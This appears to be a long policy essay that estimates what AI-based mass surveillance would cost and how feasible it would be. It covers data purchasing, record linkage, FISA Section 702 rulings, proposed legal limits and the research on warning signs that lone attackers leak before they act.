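Cameras on walls and lamp posts are cheaper to monitor than cameras on people, because there are fewer of them. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the US has 100 million of these fixed cameras, and that processing a frame from each every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumes 1,000 tokens a frame and $0.10 per million tokens. With Google's 70 tokens a frame and $0.25 per million, the same footage would cost about $5.5 billion.

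Patel also writes that AI of a given ability becomes ten times cheaper each year, so his $30 billion would fall to $300 million within two years. Some recent prices have fallen quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80 per cent in July 2026, to $0.20 per million tokens, and mentions competition from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. The newer GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million tokens.

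The lowest prices have not followed this pattern. In September 2026 OpenAI still sold an older small model, GPT-5 nano, for $0.05 per million tokens, less than GPT-6 Luna costs now. Google's small models have become more expensive with each version, from $0.075 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to $0.30 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Buyers have mostly been getting better models for similar money. If an old small model can already do a monitoring task well enough, its cost may not fall nearly as fast as tenfold a year. A government could still save money by running open-weight models on its own computers, because it would pay for hardware and electricity but not a supplier's profit.

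### Screening in stages

A government could combine a small, cheap model with a large, better one in a cascade. The small model screens everything and passes only the suspicious part to the large one. If the small model costs *s* per million tokens, the large one costs *L*, and the small one passes on a fraction *f* of the tokens, the average cost per million tokens is *s* + *fL*.

If GPT-6 Luna screened everyone's text and passed 1 per cent to GPT-6 Astra, which costs $10 per million tokens, the average cost would be $0.20 per million tokens. That is $1.46 per person per year, compared with $73 if Astra processed everything. For video, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could pass 1 per cent to Gemini 4 Argon, which has cost $4 per million tokens since 1 December 2026. This would cost $427 per person per year, compared with nearly $5,900 for Argon alone.

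The savings depend on how selective the small model is. If it passed on 5 per cent of the text, the cost would triple to $4.38. A cascade also cannot cost less than its first stage. For video, the small model accounts for $368 of the $427, so using the large model less would save little.

Saving more would require something cheaper to discard most of the footage before it reaches the small model. Some commercial cameras already filter footage this way. According to Fora Soft, a video software company, Verkada's cameras analyse footage themselves, send small images and descriptive data, and upload full video only on demand. If software in the camera passed on a tenth of the footage, and the small model passed on a tenth of that, the AI analysis would cost about $96 per person per year. This is within Bostrom's US$140, although the cameras would need more capable processors.

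Software can also skip through a recording. PPC Land reports that a new mode for Gemini uses up to 88 per cent fewer tokens to analyse a video than processing one frame a second. This helps a lot when someone wants to know, for example, when a red van arrived. It probably helps less with constant screening, where nobody knows in advance what to look for.

All these methods save money by analyzing most of the data less closely. A large model can correct a small model's false alarms, but it never receives the cases the small one missed. The cost estimates are not based on any assumption about how accurate the screening is.

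### Costs outside the calculation

Most people already carry a phone that records their messages, calls and location. But many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read the content. To read those messages, a government would need to put software on people's phones or force the services to change. Continuous video would require almost everyone to wear a camera with a battery and a permanent data connection.

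**Storage and transmission.** A year of one person's text takes up about 30 megabytes. A year of video, at sixteen hours a day and a modest one megabit a second, takes up about 2.6 terabytes, nearly 90,000 times as much. For the US population, that would be close to 900 million terabytes a year. A government could delete most of the video after screening it, but would still have to send it to a data centre unless the screening ran on the cameras. Fora Soft considers the bandwidth needed to send continuous raw video prohibitive even for ordinary security systems.

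**Human review.** Suppose the software sends a human reviewer one minute of material per person per week. At $50 an hour, that costs $43 a year for each person, about 60 times as much as processing that person's text with a small model. Covering the 340 million people in the US would take about 113,000 full-time reviewers, more than the Stasi's entire full-time staff. Less senior reviewers would cost less than FBI agents, and better software might send them less material, but human labour could still be the largest expense in the cheapest forms of monitoring.

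Somebody also has to follow up on the system's flags by questioning people, searching homes or making arrests. A ten-hour inquiry by one agent costs $500 in pay alone. The total depends on how many innocent people the system flags.

### Which kinds are affordable

A government also needs enough computing capacity. In May 2026 Google's products were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. The table compares that volume with what the US would need to monitor 340 million people with only small models at standard prices.

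| Kind of monitoring | Cost per inhabitant per year | Cost for the US per year | Tokens needed, as a multiple of Google's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text | $0.73 | $0.25 billion | 0.06 |
| 100 million existing cameras, one frame every ten seconds | $16 | $5.5 billion | 0.6 |
| A camera on every person, one frame every ten seconds | $37 | $12.5 billion | 1.3 |
| A camera and microphone on every person, one frame a second | $526 | $179 billion | 18 |

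The comparison with Google is rough because Google's total mixes small and large models, and small models need much less computing power per token. Google is also only one of several companies with large data centres. Still, a customer wanting many times Google's volume could not expect to pay today's list prices.

Almost any government that can obtain its citizens' messages can now afford to have AI process all of them. For a country of 10 million people, the small model would cost about $7 million a year. Processing phone calls would cost an amount in the same range, under $2 per person. Human review would probably cost more than the AI in both cases, but a government could limit it by looking only at the most suspicious material. Processing the whole world's messages would be harder. The AI would cost only about $6 billion a year, but it would have to process about one and a half times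 as many tokens as Google does.

A rich country could afford to have AI analyse occasional frames from existing cameras, perhaps starting with the busiest places. Recording and transcribing everyone's conversations would cost about US$35 per person, also well below US$140. This estimate assumes that a microphone is always nearby and that somebody else has paid for it.

Continuous video and sound monitoring of everybody, on the scale Bostrom describes, is not affordable today. The analysis alone would cost $526 per person, almost four times his figure of US$140, and about $4.2 trillion a year for 8 billion people. It would also take more than 400 times as many tokens as Google processes. The US could perhaps afford to cover its own population for $179 billion, which is about 0.6 per cent of its GDP and slightly less than Google expected to spend on data centres and other capital investment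 in 2026, but the computing capacity would be much harder to find. The three-stage cascade would cut the cost of analysing the video to $96 per person, but only if software in the cameras correctly discarded nine-tenths of the footage.

None of these limits protects a smaller group of people. Analysing continuous video and sound of 10,000 people would cost about $5.3 million a year, whereas following them on foot with teams of five agents would cost about $22 billion. A town with 1,000 cameras could have AI process a frame from each every ten seconds for about $55,000 a year, less than half the cost of one FBI agent. The ACLU of Florida expects such low prices to spread the technology to many security companies, and from there to shops, shopping malls and the police.

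## How scattered data becomes a file on a person

An AI model can read one person's messages for under a dollar a year, but officials who want to act on the results also have to obtain the data, work out which records belong to the same person, make recordings searchable and decide whom to look at first. During the Vietnam War, the US Army did all this by hand. It used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights, anti-war and women's groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a legal analysis from July 2026. Software can now do much of this work, though it makes different mistakes at different stages.

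### Obtaining the data

Many phone apps record their users' locations. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, buy these records and resell them, including to the US government. Just Security lists purchases that journalists and members of Congress have uncovered. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes browsing history and the contents of messages. The Pentagon admits that it buys commercial data but has not revealed how much. In March 2026, FBI director Kash Patel confirmed to Congress that the FBI also buys Americans' data, according to *US government ramps up mass surveillance with help of AI tech*.

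Police also collect data through contractors such as Flock, whose cameras local departments use to track licence plates, as The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) describes. Plate-reader software records each passing car as a line of text with its plate number, the place and the time, so years of sightings take up very little storage. If the software misreads one character, it records a sighting of somebody else's car.

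None of this requires a language model, but AI makes much more of the data useful. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "the collection and analysis of unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans", according to a New York Times story quoted in EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*. This is evidence that officials wanted to be free to do such analysis, but it doesn't show that they had done it.

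Commercial data is also patchy. Relatives share accounts, phones change hands, and people without smartphones barely appear. Someone who goes out without their phone appears in the data to have stayed at home.

### Joining records to one person

Older software joins records by finding a detail they share, such as a name or a phone number. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used one such tool, FALCON-SA, made by the data company Palantir, to link government and commercial databases and find unknown connections between people. A person can supply the shared detail through a single careless act. Ball (2026) points out in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that using an anonymous X account just once to log in to a delivery service ties the account to a real name, and perhaps to a home address.

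Language models can sometimes link records that have no detail in common, because they can recognise people from what they write and how they write it. In studies that Just Security cites, AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details. The models also work directly on reports, transcripts and posts, which analysts previously had to sort into categories. The identifications come from research, and Just Security gives no example of an agency identifying people this way.

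The more records a file joins, the more likely it is that at least one belongs to someone else. Suppose a file joins ten records, each with a 95 per cent chance of belonging to the right person. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. One wrong match can also lead to others, because a stranger's account adds that stranger's friends and opinions to the file. A match on writing style is particularly hard to check. An official can look up who owns a phone number, but has no such way to confirm that two accounts have the same author.

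### Turning sound and pictures into text

Until recently, software for searching video offered a few dozen preset searches, such as one for a red car. According to a Financial Times article that Schneier quotes, intelligence officers can now type in almost anything, such as two men handing over a bag, a person who has changed clothes several times in a day, or a vehicle that keeps driving past the same spot. A European official, whose country uses the technology in its cities, told the newspaper that they could now "look for behaviour, not objects".

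Models that transcribe speech or describe video sometimes produce false details. Speech-recognition models can output fluent sentences that nobody spoke, especially during silence or background noise. A video model given one frame every ten seconds might describe a handover that never took place if a bag appears beside one man in one frame and beside another man in the next. A reader can't tell from the text alone which details are false. An agency could check the text against the recording, unless it has deleted the video to save storage.

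### Searching by meaning

A traditional search engine finds documents that contain the words in the search. A newer kind uses a language model to convert the search and each document into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent their meaning. It returns the documents whose embeddings are most similar to that of the search. A search for "plans to move explosives" can find a message that never mentions explosives. It may also find a family discussing fireworks, because the method measures how similar two texts are, not whether anybody is planning a crime.

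Public evidence shows that US intelligence agencies have adopted automated tools for intercepted communications. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows the agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies and internet cables without a warrant for each target. In doing so, they also collect messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the procedures for choosing targets and searching the collected messages.

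*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, examines two of the court's rulings. In 2023 the court allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to use machines to label and organise intercepts, and approved a classified system that automatically extracts smaller datasets from them. In 2024 it approved a CIA tool that processes intercepts as they arrive. The court reasoned that this sorting is not a search and barely intrudes on privacy, because the information stays inside the machine until someone retrieves or uses it. An analyst still has to start each search and give a factual reason beforehand. The court was wary of letting software go further, and gave the example of an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list without human involvement.

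Much of the detail in the rulings is secret, so the note can only infer that these tools probably work like a search engine with a language model inside. Other evidence makes this plausible. Feldman (2026) writes in *The Collection Fallacy* that analysts increasingly use language models on classified systems to process raw intercepts. According to a press report quoted in Restore the Fourth's *Why Bother Querying FISA Databases When You Can Prompt Instead*, Anthropic told the Pentagon that it would let the NSA use its technology on material collected under FISA. But the public rulings confirm only that the agencies sort the intercepts automatically.

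The distinction between sorting and searching matters because the safeguards apply mainly to searches. The court has objected to FBI filtering tools that let agents select people, including Americans, from lists of those in contact with foreign targets. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants stricter rules, told The American Prospect (2026) that it is still unclear how agents pick out Americans from those lists. In a summary of the court's opinion, the Brennan Center concludes that any abuse of the tools is probably going undetected. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues more broadly that language models erode the rules meant to protect Americans who appear in this material.

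Requiring a human to start each search may protect people less than it used to. Analysts had good reason to keep searches narrow when they had to read thousands of messages themselves. If a model can summarise the results, one broad search with one written reason could cover far more people.

### From a ranking to a knock on the door

With a language model, an analyst can start with a characteristic rather than a suspect and ask for everyone who has it. Just Security's examples are asking who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views, or who is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally. Studies have found that models can accurately infer people's politics from text that never states them.

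Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 investigation, recounts news reports from early 2025 that the US government was using AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders. The programme, called "Catch and Revoke", reportedly aimed to revoke the visas of students who appeared to support Hamas. A model doing this has to distinguish support for an armed group from sympathy for civilians, sarcasm or a quotation, and even people often disagree about how to read such posts.

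A model's own estimate of its reliability is little help in deciding whom to investigate. One study of five language models found that they overestimated their probability of being right by 20 to 60 per cent. A list of cases ranked by the model's certainty may therefore look much more reliable than it is.

Human reviewers who are meant to catch such mistakes may miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output as correct. Their incentives can make this worse, since an analyst may lose their career for dismissing a warning about someone who later attacks, but may never learn that a warning they approved was false. Reviewers also usually see only what the software selected, without the ordinary messages that would have made a suspicious one look harmless.

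The person on the list may lose an immigration benefit, face extra questioning at the border, receive a visit from the police or end up on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge. They may never learn which record or inference was responsible, so they cannot correct it. This secrecy also makes errors hard to count. Just Security describes these consequences as risks and documents no case in which a language model's wrong match led to one.

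Accurate software can also do harm. Ball links to a report by the news site 404 Media that police used Flock cameras to track a man across state lines and create a pretext to search his car for cannabis. The problem was what the police wanted the data for, and better plate recognition would only have made the man easier to follow.

### Britain and China

Much less is publicly known about how British intelligence agencies use AI. The heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote in 2024 that their agencies used it to summarise, generate ideas and find key information in large amounts of data. In July 2025 the British government gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years for technologies with civilian and security uses, which may include AI. Privacy International, which campaigns against surveillance, concludes that intelligence agencies can probably also use AI to analyse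 sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It based this on leaks, procurement notices and official statements, and says that some of it is guesswork. It also found that British governments still exempt the intelligence agencies from many of their AI rules.

Amodei notes that China's government has already used AI-based surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and worries that China will export such technology to other autocracies. He doesn't describe the systems, but one of them, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, is older than today's language models. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police in the Xinjiang region used with it. The platform combined data about residents and flagged people for officers to investigate, sometimes for something as ordinary as using more electricity than usual. So a state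 doesn't need the latest AI to connect all the stages if it is willing to investigate large numbers of harmless people.

### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and often requires the government to get a judge's warrant first. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Court extended this reasoning to much shorter periods, because even a brief record could reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

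Agencies maintain that these rulings cover only data they force a company to hand over, and that they need no warrant to buy data from a willing broker. On that reading, the FBI would need a judge's approval to demand a week of someone's movements from a phone company, but could buy much the same information if it came from a weather app. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* points out that Section 702 surveillance is at least subject to a court and limits set by Congress, whereas the commercial data market operates outside that system and supplies ordinary domestic policing.

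The agencies' internal rules leave them a lot of discretion. A 2024 framework for commercial data calls for extra protection of "sensitive" datasets but lets each agency decide what qualifies, and it does not name location data as sensitive. In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. Its replacement requires AI use to be consistent with civil liberties but does not specify how, although the administration planned to issue a more detailed framework in September.

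Executive Order 12333, which has governed US intelligence agencies since 1981, and the guidelines under it treat information as separate records that an official can find, share or delete. Feldman argues that this makes no sense for an AI model trained on those records, because the model learns patterns and does not store the records. Guidance from November 2024 nevertheless applies the same rules when an agency trains a model on information about Americans. Feldman thinks this will lead agencies to use commercial models that they cannot inspect, and proposes exempting models with verifiable privacy protections.

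His proposal would make it easier for agencies to build their own tools, but it would not address what the tools infer. A rule against collecting people's political opinions achieves little if a model can infer them from records the agency already holds.

### Recording what people say in public

Amodei's example of public conversations shows how a government could build such files without buying data. It could record what people say on street corners across the country, have AI transcribe and interpret it, and combine the results into a picture of most citizens' loyalties. He presents this as a possibility and does not claim that any agency is doing it.

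His view that this would probably be constitutional is plausible but not certain. The Fourth Amendment generally does not protect what people knowingly expose to the public, so a police officer may listen to a loud conversation on a bus. But in *Katz v. United States* (1967) the Supreme Court ruled that the FBI had carried out a search when it recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth, because he could reasonably expect privacy there. Two people talking quietly on an empty street might reasonably expect it too. A court could also extend the reasoning in *Carpenter*, which protected a record of someone's movements, many of them in public, because of how much the record revealed as a whole.

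Such a case might take years to reach the Supreme Court, and the recordings would exist in the meantime. Amodei would support new legislation, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, to impose stronger limits.

### The agencies' case and the proposed limits

The Pentagon's chief technology officer has argued that no further restriction is necessary, because law and Pentagon policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that the department's AI policy is sufficient. Just Security objects that the Pentagon does not count buying Americans' data, or collecting their messages through foreign-intelligence programmes, as mass surveillance. If so, the ban does not cover the practices that most worry the Pentagon's critics.

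The case for the foreign-intelligence tools is stronger. ODNI, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, emphasises that a court reviews the Section 702 procedures every year and that they must ensure the agencies target only foreigners abroad. Even Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, in which former officials urge Congress to ask hard questions about AI, calls the Section 702 programme historically indispensable. Automation can also protect privacy. The surveillance court noted that the NSA's smaller datasets were less likely to contain Americans' information, and software that picks out three relevant messages can spare an analyst from reading three thousand. This benefit is clearest when the analyst is investigating a known suspect, since software used to discover suspects has to examine everybody.

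Courts and legislators have begun to set limits, but most remain proposals. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* examines a federal court ruling that required a warrant for certain searches of Section 702 data. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It passed the House in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a similar bipartisan bill, would also require a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans' information. It was still pending in July 2026.

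Other proposals concern the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (Boebert, June 2026) would forbid the Pentagon to buy any data about US citizens. Its single sentence has no exceptions, so it could also block routine purchases such as background checks on job applicants. Another amendment, published by the House Rules Committee, would bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance that requires a warrant. That would do little about purchased data as long as agencies maintain that they don't need a warrant to buy it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the bill would write the Pentagon's review process for military AI into law, including prohibited uses.

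The surveillance powers in Section 702 expired in June 2026, though collection may continue under existing court approvals until March 2027, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check*. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) reports that in November some Democrats on the intelligence side of the debate wanted to use the same defence bill to renew Section 702 before a new Congress could reform it. That month Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, called for Congress to make federal law enforcement agencies disclose what data they buy and how they use it.

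## What lone attackers reveal before they act

Monitoring messages, movements and conversations can prevent an attack only if the person planning it reveals something beforehand, and many attackers do. *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage* (Hagy, 2026) describes a teenager arrested by police in Maryland in April 2024 who had written a plan for two school shootings and wanted to "set the record for the most kills". He had told someone he met in hospital about the document, and that person went to the police.

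When an attacker reveals a planned attack beforehand, researchers call the disclosure leakage. It can be a plain statement, a boast, a hint, a school essay, a drawing or a social media post, and it can be deliberate or accidental. Many researchers distinguish leakage, which reaches a third party, from a threat made directly to the intended victim. Leakage matters most with lone actors, because they have no accomplices for the police to recruit as informers.

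### How many attackers leak

Estimates of how many lone attackers reveal their intent beforehand vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things and study different attackers. The FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) used police files on 63 people who carried out shootings in the US between 2000 and 2013. Of these, 35 (56 per cent) had leaked an intent to commit violence, including seven of the eight shooters under 18 and about half of the adults. The leaks didn't always concern the eventual victims. One man talked to a petrol station clerk about killing "a family".

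*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) covers 170 American mass shooters from 1966 to 2019, nearly half of whom had leaked their plans. Those who leaked were more likely to have been suicidal or to have received counselling, so Peterson and colleagues suggest that leakage may often be a cry for help.

*Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) gives a newer and much higher figure, reporting that 150 of 175 attackers (85.7 per cent) leaked. The researchers identified 370 mass public shootings between 1999 and 2024 but studied only the 171 for which they could document warning signs. *Introducing Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings (SISMS)* (Schildkraut, Greene-Colozzi and Martaindale, 2026), which describes the data, warns against applying the dataset's percentages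 to mass shootings in general. If nobody leaked before the other 199 shootings, the overall share would be about 40 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, since some leaks never reach the records.

Lone-actor terrorists also often reveal their plans beforehand. According to Knowt's *Foreshadowing Targeted Violence*, a set of study notes, Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014) examined 119 people who carried out or planned lone-actor attacks in Western countries. In 64 per cent of cases the person had told friends or family what they intended to do, and in 59 per cent they had made public statements before the planned attack.

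The FBI's 2019 study of lone terrorists covered 52 attackers in the US between 1972 and 2015. Someone else knew about the attacker's research, planning or preparation in only 25 per cent of cases, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019). The figure is probably low partly because it leaves out people who knew only that the attacker wanted to kill. A brother may hear that much without learning that the attacker has started building a bomb. The FBI also found that 96 per cent had produced writing or videos for others to see. That figure is little help in judging the chance of stopping them, because it would also include a manifesto meant to be read after the attack.

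The choice of cases can bias the figures in either direction. A study of completed attacks leaves out people like the Maryland teenager, whose leakage led to his arrest, so it underestimates the share of plotters who leak. A study that includes failed plots may overestimate it, because the police find many plots through leaks. In earlier Secret Service research on averted school attacks, 82 per cent of the plots came to light because someone reported worrying communications. Plotters who told nobody and then gave up don't appear in either kind of study.

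### Who hears it, and what they do

Schildkraut and colleagues recorded how their 175 attackers leaked. Many used more than one channel.

| How the attacker leaked | Share of attackers | What a government would have to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking to someone, or sending a text message | 69.1% | Private conversations and phones |
| Posting online for a general audience | 31.4% | Social media and forums |
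| Writing online to a particular person | 16.6% | Private online messages |
| Letters, school assignments and other writing | 13.1% | Mostly paper |
| Artwork | 10.3% | Mostly paper |

Public posts are the easiest of these to monitor, but fewer than a third of the attackers leaked in them. Similarly, the U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) reports that 23 per cent of 180 people who attacked with any kind of weapon between 2016 and 2020 had made worrying statements online. Catching what people say aloud would take a microphone near everybody, which would cost far more than reading their messages. The first row of the table combines speech with text messages, so it does not show how much a system that only read messages would miss.

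The people who hear a leak are usually close to the attacker. Schildkraut and colleagues found that they were most often friends, parents and co-workers. Silver and colleagues studied 63 shooters and found that at least one person had noticed worrying behaviour in every case. In 83 per cent of cases someone raised it with the shooter directly, and in 54 per cent someone noticed and did nothing. In 41 per cent someone reported some worrying behaviour to the police, but nobody reported a leak to them.

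Reporting was more common in the 2026 study, but the police still heard about only 45 of the 150 attackers who leaked (30 per cent). Friends and relatives may keep quiet out of loyalty, disbelief or fear of what will happen to the person they report. These reasons wouldn't stop software from reporting a leak, which is the best argument for using it. But software would lack much of the context a friend has, such as whether the speaker always talks like that.

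A report to the police may not be enough either. In 2019 a man killed 23 people at a superstore in El Paso, Texas. Lawyers for his family said his mother had called the police weeks earlier, worried that he was too young, immature and inexperienced to own the rifle he had bought. She described no threat, her son owned the gun legally, and the officer didn't ask for either of their names.

Leaks also tend to be vague until it is too late to act on them. Of the attackers in the Secret Service study, 119 had made worrying statements, more than half of them over two years before the attack. Only 41 had threatened the people they attacked, and of those, 16 had mentioned a place and 14 a time. Over a third of the 119 made a worrying statement on the day of the attack.

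Robert Bowers, who murdered 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, is an extreme example. He posted often on the social network Gab, but *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a 2026 case study, identifies only his last post as leakage. He published that post about one minute before he started shooting.

### The missing comparison

These studies show how common a sign is among attackers. To find attackers by that sign, the police would also need to know how many harmless people show it. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they compared the shooters with other people only on mental health and suicidal behaviour, and they warn readers not to treat the shooters' behaviours as predictors.

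*The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 ordinary adults in the UK, the US and Western Europe, using a survey based on characteristics recorded for the terrorists. Of the 706 adults who were asked the most sensitive questions directly, 12.8 per cent said they had expressed a desire to hurt others, 19.6 per cent said they had engaged with an extremist group's propaganda, and 10.9 per cent said they had interacted with extremists online.

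The terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, a diagnosed mental disorder, a history of substance abuse and access to a stockpile of weapons, but no single factor easily distinguished the two groups. The 64 per cent of lone actors who told friends or family is five times the 12.8 per cent of ordinary people who had expressed a desire to hurt others. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but even if the sign were five times as common among attackers, almost everyone who showed it would be harmless, because attackers are so rare.

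Some apparent warning signs were more common among ordinary people than among terrorists. In the study by Clemmow and colleagues, ordinary people reported an average of 5.3 stressful experiences in the past year, such as money trouble or a death in the family, while the terrorists' records contained 3.2. Schildkraut and colleagues count about five stressors per mass shooter, which is close to the figure for ordinary people, though the two studies used different lists. Clemmow and colleagues also compared what ordinary people said about themselves with what journalists and courts had recorded about terrorists, and those records are unlikely to include minor experiences such as a broken promise.

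The survey has other weaknesses. Its participants came from an online panel, were all between 18 and 50, and did not represent the general population. They may also have hidden embarrassing facts. Clemmow and colleagues tried a technique that conceals each person's answers, but it produced impossible negative population shares for 17 of 25 questions, so they used the direct answers instead.

A later American project shows how difficult a better comparison would be. Freilich, Chermak and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Root Causes of School Violence*, matched 157 teenage school shooters with 157 teenagers who had shot someone elsewhere and 157 students from the same schools who had committed no offence. They searched news reports, court records, social media and other public sources for information on all 471. More than half of the shooters in each group had committed earlier offences. For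 many other characteristics, the records contained too little information to compare the groups. For 94 per cent of the teenagers who had shot someone outside school, for example, they could not establish whether the teenager had ever been suicidal.

The main reason is that public records seldom show when someone doesn't have a problem. A government could fill these gaps by recording everyone's lives, but it would have to build the surveillance system before it could learn whether the signs were useful.

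### Threat assessment and the TRAP-18

Threat assessment lets police and schools use these signs without searching the whole population. It starts when someone reports a person who worries them. A team then collects information from relatives, teachers, employers and official records, and judges how likely violence is. The team tries to lower the risk by arranging treatment, settling a dispute at work, removing firearms or, if there is a case, prosecuting. The U.S. Secret Service, which pioneered the method, says these programmes "are not designed to predict who will become violent".

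*Lone Offender*, the Department of Justice's summary of a 2019 FBI study, describes lone terrorist attacks as difficult to predict. The study found no meaningful demographic profile, according to the trade publication HSToday. All 52 attackers were men, but they ranged in age from 15 to 88 and differed in race, education and family life. John Wyman, who led the FBI's threat assessment centre, told UPI (2019) that there was "no checklist or scoresheet" for deciding whether somebody is a threat.

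Assessors do use checklists, though for a narrower purpose. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed one of the best known, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18), for lone-actor terrorism. It has 18 items in two groups.

- Eight warning behaviours suggest that an attack may be close. They are planning or preparing an attack, fixation on a person or cause, identification with earlier attackers or with the role of a warrior, a first act of violence that tests the person's ability, a burst of activity, leakage, signs that the person sees violence as the last resort, and a direct threat.
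- Ten longer-term characteristics include a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, failure at work, dependence on an online community, and mental disorder.

The assessor should actively manage the case if a person shows even one of the warning behaviours, and keep watching if only the longer-term characteristics are present. Adding up the items doesn't give a probability of attack.

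*Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, a review of research on the TRAP-18, describes how Meloy and colleagues tested the tool on 22 people who carried out terrorist attacks in Europe between 1980 and 2015. Assessors who rated the same person largely agreed, scoring about 0.9 on average on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the lone actors showed 13 of the TRAP-18's 18 items.

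This test had no comparison group of non-terrorists, so it could not show how many harmless people would also meet 13 items. The assessors also knew that the people they were rating had attacked, and hindsight can make ambiguous behaviour look sinister. Because the developers had tested their own instrument, the review calls for more independent research.

These limits matter less when a team already has a reason to look at someone. The team can interview people and ask whether a new interest in guns has an innocent explanation, and a mistake may lead only to an unnecessary conversation. Using the same list on a whole population would flag lonely, unemployed and angry people, and there would be too many of them to interview.

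Clemmow and colleagues think statistical scoring is most useful somewhere between these two situations, when an agency has more reports than its staff can handle and has to decide which to examine first. Software could help there by ranking people whom somebody had already reported, which is much easier than finding one plotter among millions.

### Software that looks for threatening text

A text classifier is a program that learns from examples labelled by people to sort writing into categories, such as threatening or harmless. To learn what future attackers write, it would need many posts known to have come before attacks, and few exist. Over 25 years of American mass shootings, Schildkraut and colleagues found 55 attackers who had leaked their intent in general online posts, and the online leaks in their data appeared on at least ten platforms.

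Developers can train a program on a larger substitute dataset, such as posts that readers have labelled as threats or extremist propaganda. The program learns what readers find threatening, and its labels may match theirs almost perfectly even if it can't tell a future attacker from someone who only writes like one. This problem is serious because, according to Silver and colleagues, considerable research has found no correlation between direct threats and later attacks of this kind. They suspect that shooters avoid threatening their targets in writing because doing so would bring more police and better security.

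Language models should be better than older classifiers at interpreting threats. Schildkraut and colleagues report that 50 of the 175 attackers they studied made veiled threats, and give "People like you won't be around much longer" as an example. A search for violent words would miss that sentence, but a language model with access to the rest of the conversation might identify it as a threat. The model, like a friend of the speaker, could still be wrong about whether the speaker meant it.

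An accuracy score also depends heavily on the test. Developers often test a classifier on posts from the collection it was trained on, with similar numbers of threatening and harmless examples. It usually performs worse on a different platform, new slang or an unfamiliar cause. A convincing test would run a finished classifier, with no further changes, on all the users of a service for several years and count the attackers it found, the attackers it missed and the other people it flagged. Even a very large service might have only a handful of attackers in that time, so the result would be uncertain.

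Bowers's posts illustrate the choice developers face between detecting stated plans and detecting hatred. A classifier set to detect stated plans would have flagged him only a minute before the attack. One set to detect hatred of Jews could have flagged him much earlier, along with every other user who posted such things and never attacked anyone.

### Would a biological or cyber attacker show the same signs?

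No lone actor has yet killed large numbers of people with a pathogen or a cyberattack, so researchers have no such attackers to study. Findings about shooters would apply to them only in part.

Shooters need little preparation that others would find strange. Of the 175 shooters in the 2026 study, 30 per cent had practised at a shooting range, which is a common hobby in the US. A biological attacker would probably have to find somewhere to work, obtain equipment and repeat failed experiments. Shooters planned for ten months on average in the 63 cases where Schildkraut and colleagues could determine the length. A biological attack could take longer to prepare, which would leave more time for a leak, a suspicious purchase or an accident.

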